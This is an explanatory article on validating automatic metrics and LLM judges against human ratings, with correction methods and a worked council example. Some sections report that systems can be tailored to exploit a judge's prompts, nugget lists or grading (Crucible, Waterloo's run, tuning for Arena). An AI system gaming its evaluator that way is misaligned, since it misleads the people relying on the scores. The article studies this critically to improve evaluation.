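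| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

DeepSeek-R1 tied for first place among the ten judges on SummEval and came second to last on TL;DR. GPT-OSS 20B was last on SummEval and second on UniSumEval. A developer who chose a judge from the SummEval results alone could therefore have picked one of the worst for TL;DR. According to *TREC Auto Judge*, a project to compare judges across TREC's contests, each contest has been using its own preferred judge with little evidence that the choice is optimal.

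### Why one criterion may transfer and another may not

An evaluator needs different information for different criteria. Readability depends only on the summary, so an evaluator that recognises clear English in a news summary can probably recognise it in a summary of reviews. But the evaluator has to read the reviews to check whether a summary reports the reviewers' main opinion.

BARTScore shows how much this matters. It uses the language model BART to calculate how probable one text is, given another. Shen and Wan tried it with different pairs of texts:

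| BARTScore calculates the probability of the summary, given | Sentiment matches the reviews | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| the reviews | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| a human-written reference summary | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Both rows use the same model. Giving it the reviews raised its tau by 0.62 for sentiment but only by 0.15 for readability.

A criterion can also change its meaning between tasks. The metric SummaC checks whether a source text supports the statements in a summary. Reviews of the same business often contradict each other, while a news article rarely contradicts itself. In one of the Yelp sets, one customer of a car wash praised the price and another called it far too high. A summary that correctly reports either opinion as the majority view still contradicts at least one review. Shen and Wan suggest that scattered and varied opinions make this check harder. The better version of SummaC had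 a tau of 0.40 for sentiment and 0.30 or less for the other three criteria.

One result doesn't fit this explanation. Annotators judged whether a summary was consistent with itself from the summary alone, yet BARTScore's tau for this criterion was 0.76 when it compared summaries with the reviews and 0.23 when it compared them with the reference. This is probably because the same systems tend to do well on every criterion. GPT-3.5 had the highest human rating on all four, and Opinosis, an older system, had the lowest on all four. An evaluator that identifies generally good systems will correlate with human ratings on every criterion, including ones it doesn't measure. That correlation would disappear on a set of systems with different strengths, such as fluent systems that misreport the reviews.

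### Older metrics resembled each other more than they resembled people

Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, found this pattern across nine datasets of translations, summaries, dialogue and image descriptions. For each input, they ranked the systems by each metric and by each human criterion. They measured the distance between two rankings as the share of system pairs in opposite order, averaged over inputs. Without ties, tau is 1 minus twice this distance.

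| Rankings compared | Average distance | Equivalent tau |
|---|---|---|
| Two human criteria | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Two automatic metrics | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A human criterion and an automatic metric | 0.35 | 0.30 |

BLEU and ROUGE ranked systems much like newer metrics such as BERTScore did. Combining the metrics helped little, since even when Colombo and colleagues trained a model to predict human ratings from all of them, the correlation between its predictions and the ratings rarely exceeded 0.4. Human ratings on other criteria predicted a given rating much better, although the criteria's designers usually meant each one to measure a separate quality.

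Part of the contrast may come from how people rate. If one annotator scores a text on several criteria, a careless reading or a good first impression affects all the scores and makes the criteria look more alike. The metrics also included five variants of ROUGE, which were bound to resemble each other. Neither point explains why the metrics were so far from the human ratings, though noise in the ratings of single texts would contribute to that gap.

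The study did not include language models prompted to act as judges. Their ratings are often closer to human ratings than the older metrics' scores are, as ChatGPT's were on opinion summaries. But the judges' ratings also resemble one another, as Arena's analysis of its votes found, so agreement among several judges is weak evidence that people would agree too.

### New kinds of system

An evaluator's correlation with human ratings can change even when the evaluator doesn't. BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, yet its correlation with human ratings at WMT shifted over about ten years. Mathur and colleagues discuss a 2018 review by Ehud Reiter that bears on the probable cause, a change in the systems being compared. Early contests included rule-based systems, which received low BLEU scores and later stopped appearing. These systems translate with dictionaries and grammar rules instead of learning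 from human translations, so even a good translation may share few word sequences with the reference. If people rate these systems higher than BLEU does, the correlation is low while they take part and rises once they leave.

Language models have caused a similar problem for ROUGE. GPT-3.5, which annotators in the Yelp study rated best on every criterion, had the third-lowest ROUGE-1 score of the 14 systems. RecurSum had the third-highest ROUGE-1 score, but annotators gave it the second-lowest rating for covering the main topics of the reviews. A researcher who had validated ROUGE on older summarisers and then used it to choose among these systems would have rejected GPT-3.5.

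Kobayashi and colleagues compared 11 metrics on two generations of grammar correctors, with 12 systems in each. The older ones used statistical translation or classifiers, and the newer ones were neural. In both cases people ranked whole corrected sentences. These are the Pearson correlations for four of the metrics:

| Metric | Older systems | Neural systems |
|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 0.74 | 0.56 |
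| M² | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GLEU | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| SOME | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The correlation fell for nine of the 11 metrics but rose for GLEU. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the drops to the neural systems' more fluent and extensive rewriting, which most metrics cannot assess well. With only 12 systems, any one of these drops could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is clearer for the two most fluent texts, the rewrites that lowered M²'s correlation to −0.24. More references did not restore the earlier agreement. Adding 14 more reference corrections, three of them fluent rewrites, raised M²'s correlation only to −0.15. The same additions raised GLEU's correlation from −0.04 to 0.28, still far below its 0.85 on the neural systems alone.

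*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists reliance on old systems as one of 13 ways evaluation with language models can go wrong. Researchers want an evaluator that will identify the best future system, but they can only test it on existing systems.

### Optimising for the evaluator

Developers can undermine a validation without meaning to. Take the earlier model, in which an evaluator's score is a system's true quality plus an unrelated error. Suppose a developer builds many versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score. That version will tend to have both better quality and a more favourable error than the average version. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

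σ<sub>*q*</sub>² / (σ<sub>*q*</sub>² + σ<sub>*e*</sub>²) = *r*²,

where *r* is the evaluator's correlation with true quality across the versions. If quality varies as much as the errors do, *r* is 0.71, and a version that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. If quality varies half as much, *r* is 0.45 and the real gain is 0.8 points. A rival system of equal quality that its developer chose without the evaluator would get no such bonus, so the evaluator would rank it too low.

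A system that trains on a judge's scores, or contains the judge, can exploit errors that would rarely arise by chance. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Insider Knowledge* with Crucible, a system that answers questions from documents it retrieves. Their judge looked for *nuggets*, the separate pieces of information a good answer should contain. They modified Crucible to tailor its answers to this judge, and showed that a system can get nearly perfect scores when it has, or can predict, parts of the evaluation such as the prompt templates or the list of nuggets. Even uninformative outputs have scored highly on benchmarks that rely on judges.

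### The dispute over human assessors at TREC

The same problem is central to the debate over whether language models can replace TREC's human assessors. The 2024 contest on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tested systems that search a collection and write an answer from what they find. Teams could also enter the search stage alone by submitting a *run*, a ranked list of 100 passages for each query. Assessors grade passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and these grades determine the run's score. Here an automatic evaluator grades passages instead of generated text, but researchers still validate it by comparing how its grades and the assessors' grades rank the systems.

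Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared human assessors with UMBRELA, a tool that uses GPT-4o to grade the relevance of passages. The comparison covered 77 runs from 19 teams on 27 queries. The main score was nDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system places the most relevant passages near the top.

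| Score | Tau between run averages | Tau within each query, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, top 20 passages | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG, top 100 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall, top 100 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

They concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual assessment for ranking runs in contests like TREC. The queries came from fresh search logs, so the model could not have learned the assessors' grades in training. When assessors edited UMBRELA's grades, or graded only the passages it had not rejected, the resulting rankings were no closer to the fully manual one. UMBRELA graded more leniently than the assessors, but this need not affect a ranking. No second group of assessors graded the same queries, so the study could not show how much of UMBRELA's disagreement with the assessors would also occur between people.

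Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, rejected the conclusion. They noted that a 2023 study led by Guglielmo Faggioli found a similar tau of 0.86 but still argued against giving up human assessment. The two sides therefore disagree less about the size of the correlation than about what it justifies.

They pointed out that weak systems raised the overall tau, and that tau among the top 20 runs was 0.51. They also described a run that Clarke's team at Waterloo had designed to exploit automatic grading. The team pooled passages from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade and compare them. The run ranked fifth on UMBRELA's grades and 28th on the human assessors' grades.

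Finally, they simulated every team using UMBRELA honestly, as the last step of its search. They re-sorted each run by UMBRELA's grades, then scored it again, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with the assessors' grades.

| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, re-sorted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Re-sorting consistently raised the runs' scores under the assessors' grades, which gives teams a good reason to do it. But after it, twelve runs had an nDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades and only 0.68 to 0.72 under the assessors'. For example, suppose assessors grade passages A, B and C as 1, 3 and 0, while the judge grades them 3, 2 and 0. A system that sorts by the judge's grades returns A, B, C. This order has an nDCG of 1 under the judge's grades but about 0.80 under the assessors', because B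 should have come first.

The inflated scores are strong evidence of circularity. The drop in tau is harder to interpret, because passing every run through the same final step makes the runs more alike, and a narrower spread lowers tau even without circularity. Most of the disagreement among the top 20 existed before the re-sorting. The figure for the top five means that seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order, and a random ranking would do at least that badly 24% of the time.

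Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, support the critics with data from five earlier years of another TREC contest. When runs were ranked by nDCG, the taus between rankings based on GPT-4's grades and on human grades were 0.80 to 0.90, but some runs moved by many places. Among pairs of runs with no significant difference by human grades, GPT-4's grades showed a significant difference in 36% to 67%, depending on the year, when both sets of grades covered the same number of queries. However, GPT-4 and the assessors had graded different queries. Two groups of assessors working on different queries would also disagree about some pairs, and the study did not measure how many.

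Dietz predicts in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that validations of LLM judges will become less informative across the field. Researchers validate a judge on systems that mostly don't contain one. A good result encourages developers to build judges into their systems, which does improve them. But the systems then no longer resemble the ones in the validation, and the judge's scores increasingly reflect how much access a system has to the judge's preferences. Dietz argues that using several judges, hiding the labels or varying the prompts offers little protection, because developers can build the same measures into their systems. Developers can't build in human assessors in this way, although they can still tune systems to please human raters, as companies have done with Chatbot Arena. Even then, fresh ratings at least show what those raters prefer.

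The 2025 contest gives an early indication of whether agreement is falling. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, kept human assessors for 22 queries and compared them with a group of language models. They call the automatic grades a reliable substitute at the level of whole runs. The published nDCG scores for the top 30 passages give these taus:

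| Search runs compared | Tau |
|---|---|
| All 46 | 0.92 |
| Top 20 by human grades | 0.81 |
| Top 10 by human grades | 0.51 |

Overall agreement had not fallen sharply, although many of the leading runs used language models in their search. One baseline run re-sorted its results with a version of Qwen3 32B, a model also represented among the graders, and came seventh by both sets of grades. This is only mild evidence against the prediction, since the overview does not say how many teams used a judge like the official one. The low tau among the top ten reflects the familiar difficulty of ranking systems of similar quality.

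For the written answers, language models extracted the nuggets and checked which ones each answer contained. Assessors also checked 20 of the runs by hand, and the published automatic and manual scores for those runs have a tau of about 0.78. The manual scores were not fully independent of the models, because assessors had edited a list of nuggets that language models generated. In a separate task, teams submitted their own automatic relevance grades, and the best submissions matched the assessors' grades only 30% to 34% of the time.

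## Better ways to validate and correct an evaluator

Researchers can directly count how often an evaluator ranks the worse of two systems higher, which a correlation across many systems doesn't measure. They can also use a modest number of human ratings to correct the evaluator's scores for the systems they want to compare.

### Counting wrong decisions

A metric can mislead a developer in two ways. In a *false acceptance*, the metric reports an improvement that people do not see. In a *false rejection*, people see an improvement that the metric misses. Mathur and colleagues counted both kinds of error in 1,362 comparisons between systems from WMT's 2019 contest:

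1. Test whether the two systems' human scores differ significantly.
2. Test whether their metric scores differ significantly.
3. Group the pairs by the size of the metric's difference, and count how often people found the higher-scoring system better, worse or not significantly different.

The results for BLEU were poor:

| BLEU difference | What the human ratings showed |
|---|---|
| Not significant | One system was significantly better in about half of the pairs |
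| Significant, up to 3 points | No significant difference in more than half of the pairs |
| 3 to 5 points | No significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs |

Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points. Mathur and colleagues conclude that gains of this size matched a real improvement only about half the time. A developer could require a larger gain, but a threshold high enough to prevent most false acceptances would also reject many good ideas. Three other metrics, chrF, YiSi-1 and ESIM, made fewer errors than BLEU, and the differences they missed were smaller. Checking a result with a second metric would have helped only a little, because all five metrics in the analysis shared more than half of the errors that any one of them made.

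Some of these false acceptances were probably correct decisions. With 1,600 ratings per system and a standard deviation of 29 points, a true gap of 1 point would reach significance in about 16% of human evaluations, and a gap of 3 points in about 83%. The count therefore makes small metric gains look less trustworthy than they are. The count also comes mostly from pairs of unrelated systems, so a developer comparing versions of one model would need a separate count for such pairs.

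Kocmi and colleagues proposed pairwise accuracy, which reduces such a table to one number. That number is easier to report, but it doesn't show the size of the gain or which kind of error the metric makes.

### Comparing confidence as well as order

The soft version by Thompson and colleagues keeps some of the lost detail, because it gives more credit the closer the metric's *p*-value is to the one from the human ratings. It differs from ordinary pairwise accuracy mainly in two situations, even when the metric and the raters prefer the same system:

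- **People are sure and the metric is not.** If the *p*-values are 0.02 and 0.40, the metric gets 0.62 instead of full credit.
- **The metric is sure and people are not.** If they are 0.45 for people and 0.01 for the metric, the metric gets 0.56.

On WMT's 2022 and 2023 data, soft pairwise accuracy found 31% more significant differences between metrics on average than ordinary pairwise accuracy. For English–German in 2022, it separated 163 of 210 pairs of metrics, compared with 108 for the ordinary version. Its metric rankings also changed less when Thompson and colleagues removed some translation systems.

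The second situation exposes a weakness because human ratings are noisy and may not clearly separate two systems that really do differ. A metric that correctly detected the difference would then lose credit because its result was more certain than the human result.

Soft pairwise accuracy is still the standard measure in translation. WMT (2026) again combined its contests for metrics and for quality estimation, which scores translations without a reference. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, the official measures were soft pairwise accuracy for systems and *pairwise difference Pearson* for single segments. Pairwise difference Pearson correlates the differences between systems' scores on the same text. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* also uses soft pairwise accuracy for systems, and Kendall's tau for segments.

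A high value can still come mostly from easy pairs. In the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, chrF, which only counts shared character sequences, scored 0.89 for systems but 0.60 for segments. A metric that earned full credit on four fifths of the pairs and half credit on the rest would score 0.90. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes this kind of validation as measuring agreement across a fixed pool of systems. Counting only close pairs removes the easy ones, which a softer measure would keep.

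### Testing agreement as well as correlation

Another proposal is to make a judge pass two tests. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) applied both to 54 language models that graded 1,994 answers to questions with reference answers. Three experts had graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

1. **Correlation.** The judge's scores must have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed.
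2. **Agreement.** The judge's average Cohen's kappa with the three experts must be no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average kappa with each other, which was 0.80. Of the 36 judges, 27 passed.

The second test is meant to catch errors that don't affect a correlation. In an example from Han and colleagues, a judge that always scored 0.3 points too low could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

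In their data, however, the second test added little. The 27 judges that passed both tests all had correlations of at least 0.826, and none of the others exceeded 0.823, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same judges. The standard deviation in the agreement test also comes from just three values, one for each pair of experts, so the boundary between passing and failing is not very precise.

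The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed in 2025, compares a judge with individual human annotators. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted annotator does, with some allowance because the judge is cheaper. The judge passes the test if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators.

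Tests like these suit users who rely on individual scores, such as those who filter data with a fixed cut-off, but they do not show whether a judge ranks systems fairly. A judge that scored every answer too low by the same amount would fail an agreement test but still rank every system correctly. A judge that scored one system's answers slightly too high could pass and rank that system too high. The four models that produced the answers in *Judge's Verdict* were also among the judges, but neither test would reveal whether a judge overrated its own answers. Checking for this requires the average difference between human and judge scores for each system.

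### Correcting the judge with human ratings

Once researchers have measured that difference, they can subtract it. Suppose the judge scores many of program A's summaries and residents also grade a random sample of them. If the judge's average is 80 and residents grade the sample 6 points lower than the judge, the corrected score is 74.

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Let *H* be a human score and *J* the judge's score. If *n* outputs have both and *N* others have only the judge's score, the estimate is

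mean of *J* over the *N* outputs + mean of (*H* − *J*) over the *n* outputs.

Its expected value is the true human average, however biased the judge is. Dorner and colleagues give its variance as

Var(*J*)/*N* + Var(*H* − *J*)/*n*.

Judge scores are easy to collect, so *N* can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term shrinks only with more human ratings, and it can be larger than Var(*H*)/*n*, the variance of a plain human average. If human and judge scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, then Var(*H* − *J*) is 2(1 − ρ) times Var(*H*). At ρ = 0.5 the correction doesn't make the estimate more precise, and below that it makes it less precise.

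A weight λ on the judge's scores solves this problem:

mean of *H* over the *n* outputs + λ × (mean of *J* over the *N* outputs − mean of *J* over the *n* outputs).

This version starts from the human average and adjusts it for an unrepresentative sample. If the judge scores the residents' sample higher than the other summaries, the sample was probably a little too good, and the estimate moves down. The best weight is

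λ = Cov(*H*, *J*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*J*)],

and it gives a variance of

[Var(*H*)/*n*] × [1 − ρ² × *N*/(*N* + *n*)].

With unlimited judge scores, the last factor is 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 75% of what the human ratings would give alone. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of human ratings, so 750 human ratings with the judge are as precise as 1,000 without it.

| Correlation between human and judge scores | Human ratings saved |
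|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 81% |

The number of human ratings a judge would save depends on its correlation with those ratings across the outputs of one system. A correlation across systems, such as AlpacaEval's 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, therefore can't be used to estimate that saving.

Gao and colleagues adapted the method to comparisons between two systems. They replace *H* with the difference between the two systems' human scores on the same input, and *J* with the difference between their judge scores. The fraction of human ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between these differences. Their *prediction-powered saving ratio* averages this fraction over all pairs of systems, so a metric with a ratio of 0.4 reduces the number of human ratings needed by about 40%. A metric could have a high ratio without agreeing with human ratings. If it consistently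 scored worse outputs higher, the correction would give it a negative weight and could still save ratings.

Working with differences usually helps because a hard input tends to lower both systems' scores, and subtracting removes this shared effect. Gao and colleagues prove that using differences is not always more efficient than rating the two systems on separate inputs, but it generally was on six WMT datasets. They provide a permutation test for small samples, where the usual normal approximation may fail. Dorner and colleagues warn that with three or more systems, separate weights for each pair can produce an inconsistent ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

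The correction removes system bias whatever its cause, even if every available judge shares it. But it requires human ratings for every new system, on a random sample of the inputs. It also treats those ratings as true, so if the raters prefer padded answers, padding will raise a system's corrected score.

### Why the saving is limited

Savings in earlier applications were modest. Dorner and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Arun Chaganty and colleagues in which the metrics of the time improved data efficiency by only about 10%. In later studies with language-model judges, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50%, which would save a third of the ratings.

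Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human ratings a judge can save when it is no better than the system it grades. Their main result covers yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer is correct. If the judge's verdicts match the true ones at least half the time, but at a rate no higher than the system's success rate, the judge can save at most half of the human ratings.

The proof has two parts. One uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no other unbiased method can beat the weighted correction if it uses only the two sets of verdicts. The other shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half. A simplified version runs as follows:

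1. Suppose the judge gives each output a probability *p* of being correct, and these probabilities are accurate on average. The true verdicts still vary around *p*, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*).
2. On average, the judge gives the true verdict a probability of *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). The judge's error rate is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice the variance it leaves unexplained.
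3. If the judge errs at least as often as the system fails, its average error rate is at least 1 − *b*, so it leaves a variance of at least (1 − *b*)/2 unexplained.
4. The total variance of the true verdicts is *b*(1 − *b*). The unexplained share is at least 1/(2*b*), which is never below one half.

If a system succeeds 90% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy makes mistakes as often as the system fails. The judge can then explain at most 1 − 1/1.8, or about 44%, of the variance in human ratings, so it saves at most 44% of the ratings.

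If the judge makes half as many errors as the system, the limit on the saving rises from one half to three quarters. But if the judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing answers with its own, and the system is right wherever the judge is right, the saving is at most one ninth.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible saving stayed below half in nearly every case. The main exception came when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Savings were larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of firm verdicts, and slightly exceeded half when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

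It also rarely applies to direct comparisons between two similar systems. If people prefer one system's answer 55% of the time, *b* is 0.55, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The saving still depends on the correlation, ρ. If people prefer each system equally often and the judge's errors favor each equally often, ρ is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the judge's rate of agreement with people. A judge that agrees 70% of the time saves 16% of the ratings, and one that agrees 85% of the time saves 49%.

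### Estimating reliability without human ratings

Other researchers try to do without human ratings by comparing several judges with each other. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability parameter γ<sub>*k*</sub> for each judge *k* to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−γ<sub>*k*</sub>(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>).

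If system *i* is stronger than its opponent by 1, a judge with a reliability γ of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0.5 only 62%. A judge with a γ near zero chooses almost at random. The model estimates all the strengths and reliabilities together, and gives less weight to judges whose verdicts fit the common ranking poorly.

Weighting judges can improve on treating them all alike. On Chatbot Arena data with ten judges and 20 systems, the weighted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted one. In simulations where judges differed in reliability, the unweighted model's confidence intervals missed the true strengths more often as the data grew, because they narrowed around a wrong value.

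No such model can detect an error that all judges share. Suppose all judges overrate each system *i* by a shared amount *d<sub>i</sub>*. Their verdicts on systems *i* and *j* then depend on (*s<sub>i</sub>* + *d<sub>i</sub>*) − (*s<sub>j</sub>* + *d<sub>j</sub>*). Unbiased judges would produce the same verdicts if the systems' true strengths were *s<sub>i</sub>* + *d<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>* + *d<sub>j</sub>*, so no number of verdicts can distinguish the two cases. Weighting the judges may even increase the error. If four judges reward length and a fifth does not, the fifth fits the common ranking worst and may get the least weight. Xu and colleagues note that γ measures how strongly a judge follows the estimated ranking, not whether the judge is right, and they leave shared biases to future work.

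*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also estimates systematic disagreements between judges, as well as their reliability. In its example, one expert and two generalists judge a coding task. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. The expert prefers A 62% of the time, and each generalist only 15% of the time. Pooling the verdicts gives A about 31% of the wins, and collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The paper's model detects that one judge disagrees with the other two, but its consensus ranking still puts B first, so correcting the ranking requires knowing which judge is the expert.

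They also added a biased source that favoured a fixed group of systems and supplied about as many comparisons as all the other judges together. These are the Spearman correlations with the ranking each model gave before the addition:

| Data | Reliability and disagreement | Reliability only |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | −0.27 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 0.06 |
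| In-house dataset | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Modelling disagreement helped on the three public datasets, but only the UltraFeedback ranking kept much of its original order. Yu and colleagues warn that severe coordinated bias can shift the consensus, and they recommend the model as a diagnostic tool.

How much we can learn from unlabelled scores also depends on the grading scale. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a judge with only two grades can rank systems correctly even if it is quite inaccurate, as long as it makes errors at the same rates on every system and passes good answers more often than bad ones. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A system with 60% good answers gets a pass rate of 66%, and one with 70% gets 72%, so the judge overestimates both systems but still ranks them correctly.

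With three or more grades, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose all of system X's answers deserve a 2, while 40% of system Y's deserve a 1 and 60% deserve a 3. The true averages are 2.0 for X and 2.2 for Y. A judge that gives a 3 to half of the answers that deserve a 2, and makes no other errors, produces averages of 2.5 for X and 2.2 for Y. It treats answers of the same quality alike, whichever system wrote them, but still ranks the two systems in the wrong order. Without human grades, nobody can tell that it overrates answers that deserve a 2.

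Vossler and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis under different assumptions about the judge's errors to see whether the ranking changes. This shows how fragile the ranking is, but not which assumption is correct. Requiring a judge to make the same errors on every system also assumes away system bias, the main reason to doubt judges.

### Choosing between two versions of a model

Suppose the supplier of the council's program A offers an updated version. The two versions are likely to be close in quality, so a published correlation across unrelated systems is weak evidence about which is better. Staff could use a judge to help them decide, as in the following example with invented scores.

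1. **Set the rule in advance.** Residents grade summaries from 0 to 100. The council will switch if a 95% confidence interval for the improvement lies entirely above zero. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2 points.

2. **Run both versions on the same fresh inputs.** Staff collect the minutes of 5,000 meetings that neither they nor the supplier used to develop or select the update. The judge scores both summaries of every meeting without being told which version wrote them.

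3. **Run a pilot.** Residents grade both summaries of 100 randomly chosen meetings, also without knowing the version. The difference between their two grades has a standard deviation of 20 points. Its correlation with the difference between the judge's scores is 0.5. The 95% interval for this correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.63, so with unlimited judge scores the eventual saving could be anywhere from 11% to 40%. If staff have several judges to choose from, this correlation is a better guide than published agreement with Chatbot Arena.

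4. **Calculate how many meetings residents must grade.** Without the judge, the number is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 2², or about 785. With the judge's scores for all 5,000 meetings, it falls to about 613. The pilot's 100 meetings count towards this total. Staff choose the rest at random, because grading only the meetings where the judge is unsure would bias a simple average.

5. **Correct the judge's result.** On the 613 graded meetings, residents score the update 1.5 points higher on average, and the judge scores it 2.8 points higher. On the other 4,387, the judge scores it 3.0 points higher. If the judge's differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best weight is 0.88. The estimated improvement is 1.5 + 0.88 × (3.0 − 2.8), or about 1.7 points.

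6. **Apply the rule.** The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.1 points, so the council switches, although the improvement may be very small.

If staff had used the judge alone, they would have reported an improvement of 3.0 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 3.3. That interval is narrow because it covers only the chance variation in the judge's scores, not the judge's bias towards the update. Repeating the comparison with a second judge might have exposed the bias, unless the second judge shared it.

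Using the judge reduced the number of meetings residents had to grade by 172, or 22%. If the pilot correlation had been 0.2, the reduction would have been less than 4%, and staff might reasonably have used human grades alone. With a correlation of 0.9, residents would have needed to grade only about 171 meetings.

Staff should also record the gain in the judge's score and the residents' verdict each time they compare two versions. After a few dozen updates, they could make the kind of count that Mathur and colleagues made for BLEU, using their own judge and closely related versions. They would then know how large the gain has to be before it is worth asking residents to check it.
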